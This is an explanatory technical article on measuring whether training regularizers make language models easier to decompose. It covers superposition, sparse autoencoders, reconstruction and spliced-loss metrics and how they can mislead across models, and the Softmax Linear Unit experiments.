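# Measuring whether a trained model has become easier to decompose

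## What it means for a model to become easier to decompose

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of machine learning, try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Most start with a finished network and look for a way to decompose it. A smaller group adds a penalty or constraint during training to make the finished network easier to decompose, then reports a score as evidence that the method worked. Researchers built most of these scores to choose between analysis tools on one fixed network, and using them to rank two different networks raises additional problems.

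### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A language model does this at every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The numbers a layer produces at a token are the layer's activations. A list of *d* activations is a vector, or a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space, and each coordinate is the activation of one neuron.

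Many neurons in a network respond to several things that have no obvious connection, which makes the network hard to read neuron by neuron. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars (cited in Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, and researchers commonly assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the model represents more than *d* features, so their directions overlap.

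Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three colour features (red, green and blue) and only two neurons. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), which makes three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The network represents a colour by adding the three arrows, each multiplied by the amount of red, green or blue in that colour. The first neuron therefore reacts to all three features.

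The features can be read back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with each arrow and setting negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, so only red remains after the ReLU. Red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so red and green remain, but at half their true strength. This distortion is called interference. When all three features are active, the original amounts can't be recovered, because different colours land on the same point. White lands on the origin, as black does, and a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). If at most two features can be active at once, each point again corresponds to only one set of amounts.

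Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important and placed them at right angles, the tidiest geometry of the three cases described here. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs (80% sparsity), the network represented four features, and at 90% sparsity it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

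Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as one possible explanation of polysemanticity and lists others. For instance, two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet both neurons respond to both features.

Researchers now disagree about how much superposition explains in large models. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic cases had ordinary causes, such as flawed architectures and weak tools. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire, and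 found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) still count some neurons as genuinely polysemantic in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. And in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that holding the rise in a model's loss to 2.9% required keeping about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 286,000 in the largest.

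In 2023 an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 90% figure because the models and thresholds differ, but Cammarata credits both better tools and newer models for the change. If a score can change that much partly because the tool improved, a difference in score between two models should be interpreted carefully.

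### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

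$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each entry of $h$ belongs to one latent, and its size is the strength with which that latent is active on the token. The matching column of $W_D$ is the latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the biases $b$ to minimize the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

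The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity by summing the entries of $h$, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Training usually holds the columns of $W_D$ at a fixed length. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every entry of $h$ and doubling every column.

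Two numbers, L0 and dictionary width, describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. (The loss uses the sum of the entries because gradient-based training cannot minimize a count directly. Some variants, such as TopK SAEs, instead control the count by keeping the K largest latents on each token and zeroing the rest.) Dictionary width is the total number of latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of dimensions in its activations. L0 was between 80 and 320, so on average fewer than one latent in 200 was active on a token.

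L0 means little without the SAE's width. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1. It could do this by reserving one latent for every activation vector that ever occurs, but nobody would learn anything about how the model works from such a lookup table.

### The claim, and why it is harder to test than it looks

A regularizer is any penalty or constraint that developers add to training. In the simplest case they minimize

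$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha R$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss (for a language model, its error in predicting the next token), $R$ is the penalty and $\alpha$ its strength. Regularizers are common in machine learning, often as a guard against overfitting; here the purpose is to make the model easier to decompose. The baseline model is the same model trained without the regularizer. The claim under study is that the same analysis works better on the regularized model than on its baseline.

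The post *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* makes the claim most directly. It trains a four-layer, character-level language model on Shakespeare together with a set of SAEs, and adds the SAEs' losses to the model's own. These losses, which normally train only the SAEs, therefore also changed the model's activations. The post then trains fresh SAEs on the regularized model and on a baseline, and finds that on most layers the regularized model lost less accuracy at a given L0.

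Other work constrains the weights, the numbers that connect one unit to another. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. The circuits they extracted (subsets of units and connections that suffice for a task) were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model, one without the constraint, of comparable loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same analysis to weight-sparse and dense models and reports that many single weights can be explained in the sparse models, far more than in the dense ones.

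When two SAEs are compared on the same model, they receive the same vectors $x$ and the model's computation is unchanged. A lower error at equal L0 and width then at least means that one SAE describes those vectors more compactly. Even so, the scores can disagree. Karvonen and colleagues found that one SAE design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. A regularizer, however, changes $x$ itself, and other things can change along with it.

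Capability is the most obvious of these, because a model that has learned less has less inside it to explain. In the extreme case, a model produces the same activations on every input, and they are trivial to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues report that, at a fixed model size, sparser weights make circuits smaller but predictions worse, so they compare circuits between models of similar loss. This control is sensible but incomplete, because two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things.

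The scale of the activations can change too. Suppose the regularized model halves all its activations and a later layer doubles its weights to compensate, so the model's behaviour stays the same. An SAE with its biases and latent activations halved to match now has a quarter of the squared error and half the sparsity penalty at the same L0, even though the model is no easier to decompose. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* divides the reconstruction loss by the size of the activations to stop training from shrinking them.

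The number of features the model represents may also fall, as it did in the small networks with two dimensions. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared ordinary toy networks with mixture-of-experts networks, which contain several "experts" and use only some of them for each input. With equal numbers of parameters, the mixture-of-experts networks showed less superposition and stayed close to one feature per dimension. The ordinary network represented more features and reconstructed its inputs better. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap closed as the number of experts grew. An analyst who measured only the overlap between features would have preferred the mixture-of-experts networks in every case and missed the features that some of them left out.

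Finally, the SAE settings that suit one model may not suit the other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. If a regularizer changes how many features are active on a typical token, using the same K for both models can accidentally favour either one. Using the same $\lambda$ can too, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. A fair comparison therefore requires testing a range of settings on each model.

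### Scores, gaming and real gains

Researchers use five kinds of scores to measure whether a model has become easier to decompose. Reconstruction at a given sparsity measures how closely an SAE's output matches the activations at a stated L0. Spliced loss is the model's next-token loss when the SAE's output replaces the activations. An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written description of it. Splitting rates measure how often a broad latent divides into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, and absorption rates measure how often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. Circuit size is the number of units or connections that are enough to perform a given task.

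Any of these scores can be gamed in two ways. One is gaming by optimization, in which a score improves because training targeted the score itself or something very close to it. For example, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) inserted an SAE into a model and then trained small additions to the model's weights, so that its predictions with the SAE in place came closer to those of the original model. A lower spliced loss after such training shows that the training worked, but does not necessarily mean that anyone understands the model better. The paper's reported improvements on other SAE scores are better evidence of that. Using fresh SAEs, as in the Shakespeare experiment, removes one version of the problem, because the SAE being tested did not develop alongside the model. However, the model still learned to suit very similar SAEs.

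A score is gamed by side effect when it rises because something else changed, such as the scale of the activations or the number of features represented, even if nobody was trying to raise it. SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to read, may be an example. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, it raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, but it may also have made some already obscure features harder to interpret. A count of readable neurons would not detect the second effect. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* acknowledges that its own scores could similarly improve if the model merged several features into each latent, though the experimenters saw no sign of this in the features they worked with.

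Unlike both of these, a real gain is better recovery of what the model computes. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four questions that the literature often conflates: whether a method recovers the true underlying structure, whether descriptions of latents make discriminating predictions, whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses, and whether the result is useful for some task. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Nobody knows the true structure of a real language model, so evidence of a real gain has to come from correct predictions about new inputs and from interventions, where someone changes an internal quantity and the model responds as the explanation implied.

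Gao and colleagues, who call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", give an example of such a prediction. One of their circuits determines how to close a nested list in Python code by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If that account is right, a longer list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full model made those mistakes. Interventions need more care, because an edit can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive until the edit itself activated it.

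Even a correct prediction is evidence only about the regularized model. To show that the regularizer made the model easier to decompose, researchers would have to put the same effort into the baseline and get fewer correct predictions, or less control over the baseline's behavior.

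## Reconstruction and spliced loss: what the formulas allow

Claims that a model has become easier to decompose usually start from how closely an SAE reconstructs the model's activations and how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. Both measurements give steady results without labelled data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four variants of one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished differences between the variants from random variation with any confidence, and those seven included all four reconstruction scores.

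A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin notes that an arbitrary function of the latents would pass the same tests if it always gave the same answer. Chanin's variants also shared one underlying model. With two models, the value of each formula can change in more ways, and we can find most of them with a little algebra.

### Squared error, explained variance and the frontier

Mean squared error (MSE) is the reconstruction term of the SAE's training loss, averaged over many tokens:

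$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

On its own this number means little, because it depends on the scale of the activations. Explained variance compares it with the error of the crudest reconstruction, one that outputs the mean activation $\mu$ on every token:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|_2^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 1 and the constant output scores 0. *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on a method for training SAEs, uses this formula. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the error in the numerator instead, which ignores any constant error. An SAE whose output was off by the same vector on every token would score 1 on that version but lower on the formula above.

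The fraction in the formula is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports it as normalized MSE.

One trained SAE gives one pair of numbers, an L0 and an error. To trace a sparsity–reconstruction frontier, researchers train several SAEs of the same width on the same activations, changing only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ (or K, for TopK SAEs). They then plot error against L0 and join the best points. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) did this by varying $\lambda$ in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200. Researchers can't set L0 exactly through $\lambda$, so comparing SAEs at L0 = 128, for example, often requires interpolating between neighbouring ones. One frontier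 is better than another if its error is lower at every L0. If the two cross, which one is better depends on the L0 at which they are compared.

### How reconstruction can improve for free

Scale is the simplest case. Halving all the activations cuts both the squared error and the variance it is divided by to a quarter, so explained variance stays the same. Most transformers rescale a layer's input before using it, so training can change the scale of the activations without making the model's predictions much worse. Raw MSE is therefore a poor way to compare two models, and explained variance is better.

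But dividing by the variance creates another problem, which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out in detail. In many transformers a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, the first principal component. Call its share of the variance $w$. The unexplained fraction splits into two parts:

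$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{top}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs copy the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the term with $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{top}}$ nearly vanishes. That leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w}$$

In Delisle and Tan's experiments on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The total-variance figure understated that error by a factor of about 890.

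Suppose two models have SAEs that both miss 20% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that direction holds 90% of the variance in the baseline model, explained variance is 98%. If a regularizer raises that share to 99% in the other model, explained variance is 99.8%. The unexplained fraction is ten times smaller, even though the SAE reconstructs the other directions no better.

The distortion can also hide a real improvement. In DINOv2-base, an image model, Delisle and Tan measured an unexplained fraction of 0.013 overall and 0.343 outside the dominant direction. Adding registers (extra tokens that take over the massive values) cut that direction's share of the variance from 96% to about 4% and nearly closed the gap between the two fractions. Explained variance would drop after such a change unless the SAE's error outside that direction fell about 26-fold.

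A 2026 research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, describes something similar in two real models, Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. With TopK SAEs at K = 8 in a middle layer, explained variance was 0.807 for the small model and 0.961 for the large one. Yet the large model had almost four times the squared error per token (161 against 44). Its explained variance was higher only because its activations had about 18 times the variance. Running each model on its reconstructed activations raised the loss by 66% in the small model and by 76.5% in the large one.

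That last difference is weak evidence because the confidence intervals overlapped. The same pattern appeared at all six values of K in the main experiment, but each SAE had trained on only 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens at K = 32, the large model did slightly better, with a rise of 8% against 10%. The ranking of two models can therefore change because one of them needs a longer SAE training run.

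If a regularizer confines the activations of a 768-dimensional layer to a flat 20-dimensional slice, an SAE can use any 20 perpendicular directions in that slice, together with their opposites, as a dictionary of 40 latents. (It needs the opposites because a latent's activation can't be negative.) The reconstruction is exact, and L0 is at most 20 because at most one latent in each opposite pair is active at a time. Both remain true however the 20 directions are rotated within the slice, so reconstruction error gives no reason to think that any of these dictionaries contains the directions the model uses.

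Principal component analysis (PCA) reconstructs activations from the few directions along which they vary most, so comparing an SAE with it helps check whether the SAE has found more than a small subspace. Delisle and Tan's SAEs had, since with 64 active latents they reconstructed the variance outside the dominant direction better than PCA did with 64 components. If a regularizer improves PCA's reconstruction as much as the SAE's, the most likely explanation is that the activations now have fewer effective dimensions.

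A milder version of this happens whenever a model represents less. Gao and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with K fixed at 32 on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design, and found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same normalized error. A regularizer that makes a model behave more like a smaller one should therefore improve its frontier.

The unlimited lookup table described earlier reconstructs perfectly at an L0 of 1, which Gao and colleagues mention as a reason not to treat the frontier as the final goal. No real dictionary is unlimited, but a regularizer can reduce the number of entries the table needs. Before the first layer of a language model runs, the vector for a token often depends only on which token it is. One latent per vocabulary entry then gives a perfect score, but the analyst learns only which token was present, which was already known. If a regularizer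 makes activations in later layers cluster around a limited number of points, an ordinary SAE can score well there in the same way, without revealing how the model produces those points or uses them.

Finally, one latent may merge several features. Suppose that a model represents colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle), with each of the four features either fully present or absent. A dictionary with separate latents for red, blue, square and circle has an L0 of 2. Another dictionary, with latents for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, has the same width and the same perfect reconstruction, but its L0 is 1. It looks twice as good on the frontier even though the model treats colour and shape separately. (Absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one, also lowers L0 at no cost in error.)

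When the model is fixed, only the dictionary can merge features in this way. When a sparsity penalty shapes the model too, training can lower the penalty by making features occur together more often or at fixed relative strengths, which makes them easier to merge. Testing reconstruction on inputs with unusual combinations of features may reveal the problem, because a merged latent for "red square" doesn't help reconstruct a red triangle. Even when the model stays the same, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, since tests on artificial data have found SAEs that reconstruct well while recovering few of them.

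### Running the model on the reconstruction

To measure spliced loss, the experimenter runs the model up to a chosen layer, replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at each token, and runs the remaining layers as usual. The average loss in this run is the spliced loss, $H^*$. The unmodified model's loss is $H_{\text{orig}}$, and the loss gap is $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$.

Spliced loss differs from squared error because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. If $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ is the error and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, then for small errors the change in loss at a token is approximately

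$$\Delta H \approx g \cdot \delta$$

A large reconstruction error barely changes the spliced loss if later layers are insensitive to its direction, while a small error in a sensitive direction can raise the loss a lot. Even so, reconstruction error and spliced loss tend to rise and fall together on a fixed model. Gao and colleagues found a smooth relationship between squared error and the loss gap as they widened their SAEs at constant L0, but it broke down when they changed K after training.

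A low spliced loss doesn't guarantee that the model is still computing its answer in the usual way. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the output of the small language model GPT-2 instead of its activations. One such SAE had a loss gap of 0.144 with an L0 of 27.5, while a conventional SAE with nearly the same gap, 0.145, needed an L0 of 69.4. But the activations in later layers were much further from the original model's than with the conventional SAE, so the spliced model may have reached similar predictions by a different route. When Braun and colleagues also trained the SAE to preserve later activations, L0 rose only to 36.8 and the gap was 0.125. The later activations then stayed about as close to the original model's as with the conventional SAE.

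Braun and colleagues considered whether this was a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. They argued that explanations should account for as much of a network's performance as possible, so it is sensible to train for that directly. Their argument is stronger for a frozen model, where only the dictionary can change. If the model's weights can also change, the later layers can adapt to the SAE's particular errors, which is also how fine-tuning a model around a fixed SAE lowers the spliced loss.

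The loss gap can also shrink because the chosen part of the model no longer matters. In the language model Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the output of layer 13's attention, the component that moves information between tokens, with zeros. The loss rose only from 2.543 to 2.557, so an SAE that output nothing would have had a gap of 0.014 there. If a regularizer moves work from the layer under study into another, the SAE's gap falls and the work becomes harder to detect.

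### Loss recovered, and an example where it misleads

A gap of 0.2 is hard to judge in isolation. Loss recovered puts it on a scale by using a third loss, $H_0$, from a run in which zeros replace the activations. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

The form on the right shows the difficulty more clearly. The numerator of its fraction is the loss gap and the denominator is the damage done by deleting the activations, so anything that makes deletion more harmful raises the score.

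The denominator varies greatly even within one model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, deleting the output of the MLP (the component that processes each token separately) raises the loss by 0.045, while deleting the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) raises it by 27.8. The same loss gap of 0.02 would give a loss recovered of 0.56 for the MLP output and 0.9993 for the residual stream.

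For SAEs on one part of one model, this hardly matters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that replacing activations with their mean instead of zeros, or simply reporting the gap, would change the labels on the axis but leave the ranking of the SAEs the same. All the SAEs share the same $H_{\text{orig}}$ and $H_0$. Two different models don't, so the guarantee disappears. Here is an invented example:

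| | Baseline model | Regularized model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untouched loss, $H_{\text{orig}}$ | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Spliced loss, $H^*$ | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Zero-ablated loss, $H_0$ | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Loss gap | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Loss recovered | 0.971 | 0.972 |

The last row comes from

$$\frac{3.2 - 10.0}{3.0 - 10.0} = \frac{6.8}{7.0} \approx 0.971, \qquad \frac{3.4 - 14.0}{3.1 - 14.0} = \frac{10.6}{10.9} \approx 0.972$$

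The regularized model predicts worse to begin with, and its loss rises more when the SAE is spliced in, yet it scores 0.001 higher on loss recovered. With the baseline's denominator of 7.0, it would have scored 0.957. A larger $H_0$ would widen its small advantage, and at $H_0 = 30$ the regularized model would score 0.989.

A zero-ablated loss of 30 is realistic, since zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B gives 30.4. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 256,000 possible tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5. Zeroing therefore does more than remove information. It puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, where it assigns high probability to wrong tokens. The resulting loss depends on details such as how far the usual activations are from zero, which a regularizer can change without making anything easier to understand.

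Replacing activations with their mean gives a better justified zero point, according to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, but each model still has its own denominator. They found an SAE at one attention site in Gemma-7B with a loss recovered above 1, meaning the model predicted better with the SAE than without it. The text they used differed from the model's original training data, and replacing the activations at that site with a constant could reduce the loss. The imperfect reconstruction had therefore improved the predictions by removing something unhelpful. Researchers can catch such cases by also measuring the KL divergence between the untouched and spliced models' predictions, which rises whenever the predicted probabilities change, for better or worse.

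### Splicing several layers at once

An explanation of a whole model has to cover more than one layer, so *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* inserts SAEs at every layer and calls the resulting rise in loss the compound cross-entropy loss increase. It plots this increase against the sum of L0 over all the SAEs. Errors can build up because each SAE after the first receives activations that earlier SAEs have altered.

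Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, give a way to measure this interaction. If $\Delta_S$ is the loss gap with SAEs at a set of layers $S$, and $\Delta_\ell$ is the gap with an SAE at layer $\ell$ alone, then

$$\text{overinteraction} = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_\ell$$

A value of zero means that the joint damage equals the sum of the damage at each layer. With ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues found large negative values, so the joint damage was well below the sum. A plausible reason is that information lost at one layer can't be lost again at the next. Good scores at single layers therefore don't give a reliable estimate of compound loss.

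Spliced loss also depends on how the SAEs are spliced in. In sequential splicing, each SAE receives activations already altered by the earlier SAEs. In teacher-forced splicing, each SAE receives clean activations from a separate, unmodified run. If ordinary SAEs replace the whole residual stream at every token, the last teacher-forced SAE overwrites the output of the earlier ones, so errors don't accumulate. Only sequential splicing tests whether the explanations work together.

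Poduval and colleagues used both versions to test SAEs that model only the information in a layer that can't be predicted from an earlier layer. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones at every K they tried (0.780 to 0.864, against 0.823 to 0.902), but their teacher-forced loss was lower at every K. At K = 320 it was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the model with no SAE spliced in. In sequential splicing, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest K and worse at K = 160 and 320. Reconstruction and spliced loss can therefore give different rankings of SAEs even when the model stays fixed.

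A regularized model can have a lower compound loss without being easier to decompose, because SAEs describe the activations between layers and leave out the computation inside each layer. Suppose training concentrates most of the computation in one layer and the others barely change their input. Once the first SAE has turned the activations into a sum of a few directions, the next SAE receives almost the same sum, which is easy to reconstruct again. Compound loss stays low, but the computation in that one layer remains unexplained. A smaller drawback is that adding up L0 hides how the active latents are distributed. A total of 250 across five SAEs could mean 50 at each, or 10 at four and 210 at the fifth.

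### Remedies and their limits

For explained variance, Delisle and Tan recommend scoring the SAE outside the dominant direction. Normalizing each token's activations first can have a similar effect. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the unexplained fraction of variance outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total unexplained fraction on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on normalized ones. The two measures can rank SAEs differently. When Delisle and Tan rescaled Qwen-2.5-7B's activations to even out the variance between directions before training an SAE, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 39%, but total error rose to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE. A comparison should therefore normalize and score both models the same way, and preferably report both measures. Removing one direction does not address merged features or a general loss of dimensions.

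Reporting the absolute loss gap ranks the models in the invented example correctly, since the baseline's gap of 0.2 is better than the other model's 0.3. The spliced loss is also informative if both models use the same tokens and test text, because it measures how well the explained version of each model predicts. The baseline is better on this measure too, at 3.2 against 3.4. But a model can have a small gap because it relies little on the layer under study, and a model that ignored the layer would have no gap at all.

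Matching the models' own losses removes some of that advantage. In the example, a researcher could stop training the baseline when its loss reaches 3.1, or train the regularized model longer until its loss reaches 3.0. But models with equal average loss can still have different abilities, and nobody would otherwise use a baseline whose training was stopped early. A researcher could also enlarge the regularized model to make up the difference, but the same K would then be a smaller fraction of its dimensions.

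Comparing whole frontiers is better than comparing single points, because the choice of L0 can create a difference or hide one. Karvonen and colleagues found clear gaps in loss recovered between SAE designs below an L0 of 100, and most of these gaps shrank between 100 and 500. However, a frontier has every problem of the score on its vertical axis. For example, the entire squared-error curve moves down if the activations shrink, and the entire loss-recovered curve moves up if zero ablation becomes more harmful.

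In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a more meaningful unit for spliced loss, the amount of pretraining compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. Using a curve of loss against training compute, the researcher finds the compute at which an ordinary model's loss equals $H^*$, then divides it by the compute used to train the original model. Gao and colleagues did this for an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

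In the invented example, suppose that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2. (Real curves flatten out, so this can hold only over a short range.) The baseline's spliced loss of 3.2 is then the loss it would reach without an SAE on 10% of its training compute. The regularized model's loss matches about 32% of the baseline's compute before splicing and 1% after. This measures the capability lost to regularization and the SAE's errors in the same unit, and shows that two models with equal loss recovered differ tenfold in equivalent compute after splicing.

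The conversion requires a set of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute. Researchers also have to state which curve and which starting point they used, because dividing by the regularized model's own effective compute, instead of the baseline's, would give about 3% and leave out the regularizer's effect on loss. A spliced model may also make quite different mistakes from a model trained with less compute, even if their average losses match. For instance, the SAE could preserve common grammar and lose rare facts, while the other model had learned some of each.

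## Experiments that train the same model with and without a regularizer

Algebra can show that a score might rise without any gain in understanding, but not how often that happens. To find out, researchers train a model twice, with and without the regularizer, and measure both copies in the same way. A difference between the scores can't be due to anything the copies share, such as the data or the number of layers, but it could be due to something else that changed along with the regularizer. The reliability of these experiments therefore depends on how well they control for such changes.

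### Softmax linear units

Before SAEs came into common use on language models, researchers mostly judged how readable a model was by looking at its neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons easier to read by replacing the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each MLP. Their replacement, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a weight:

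$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The weights in a layer add up to 1, so raising one neuron's weight lowers the others. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). A feature therefore keeps most of its strength if it is concentrated in one neuron and loses most of it if it is spread over many.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more readable, but it hurt predictions about as much as making the model 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, after the SoLU. They trained pairs of models with up to 50 billion parameters. In most cases, the losses within a pair differed by no more than about 0.01, on losses between 1.6 and 3. The pairs also performed similarly overall on seven sets of downstream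 tests, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. A general loss of capability therefore can't explain the difference in readability.

To measure that difference, some of the authors rated 60 neurons from each model at five sizes, in random order and without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they had one to two minutes to read about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly and decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The gain from 35% to 60% mentioned earlier is for the models with 1 to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of about five of the 60 neurons, or roughly one standard error, so it is weak evidence of any gain at that size. The 25-point gap in the smaller models is much harder to attribute to the choice of neurons, since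 it appeared at four sizes.

The most useful control was a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. Its share of readable neurons was about halfway between those of the baseline and the SoLU model. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the LayerNorm, which the experimenters added to repair the loss, rather than from SoLU.

Other ordinary changes can have similar effects. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret when researchers first studied it. After architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Better tools may account for part of that change, but researchers who test a regularizer on an outdated architecture could still credit it with fixing a problem that newer baselines don't have.

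LayerNorm also complicates the SoLU result because its output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its input. If SoLU has shrunk every activation in a layer, LayerNorm enlarges them again, so features spread over many neurons can remain as small activations and still affect the output. The raters wouldn't have seen these features because they looked only at the strongest activations, and only at values from before the LayerNorm.

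Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that this was happening. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, examples unrelated to those words were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and not blind. They suspected that many features carried by weak activations were essential to the model's predictions and harder to study than in an ordinary model. Performance recovered once LayerNorm made small activations usable again, which fits this explanation.

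They later added a caveat to the paper saying that they had become more pessimistic about the rating itself. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, especially if the architecture pushes large activations to be clean. This is close to a textbook case of gaming by side effect, because nobody trained the models on the ratings, but SoLU helps most with the part of a neuron's behaviour that the raters inspected.

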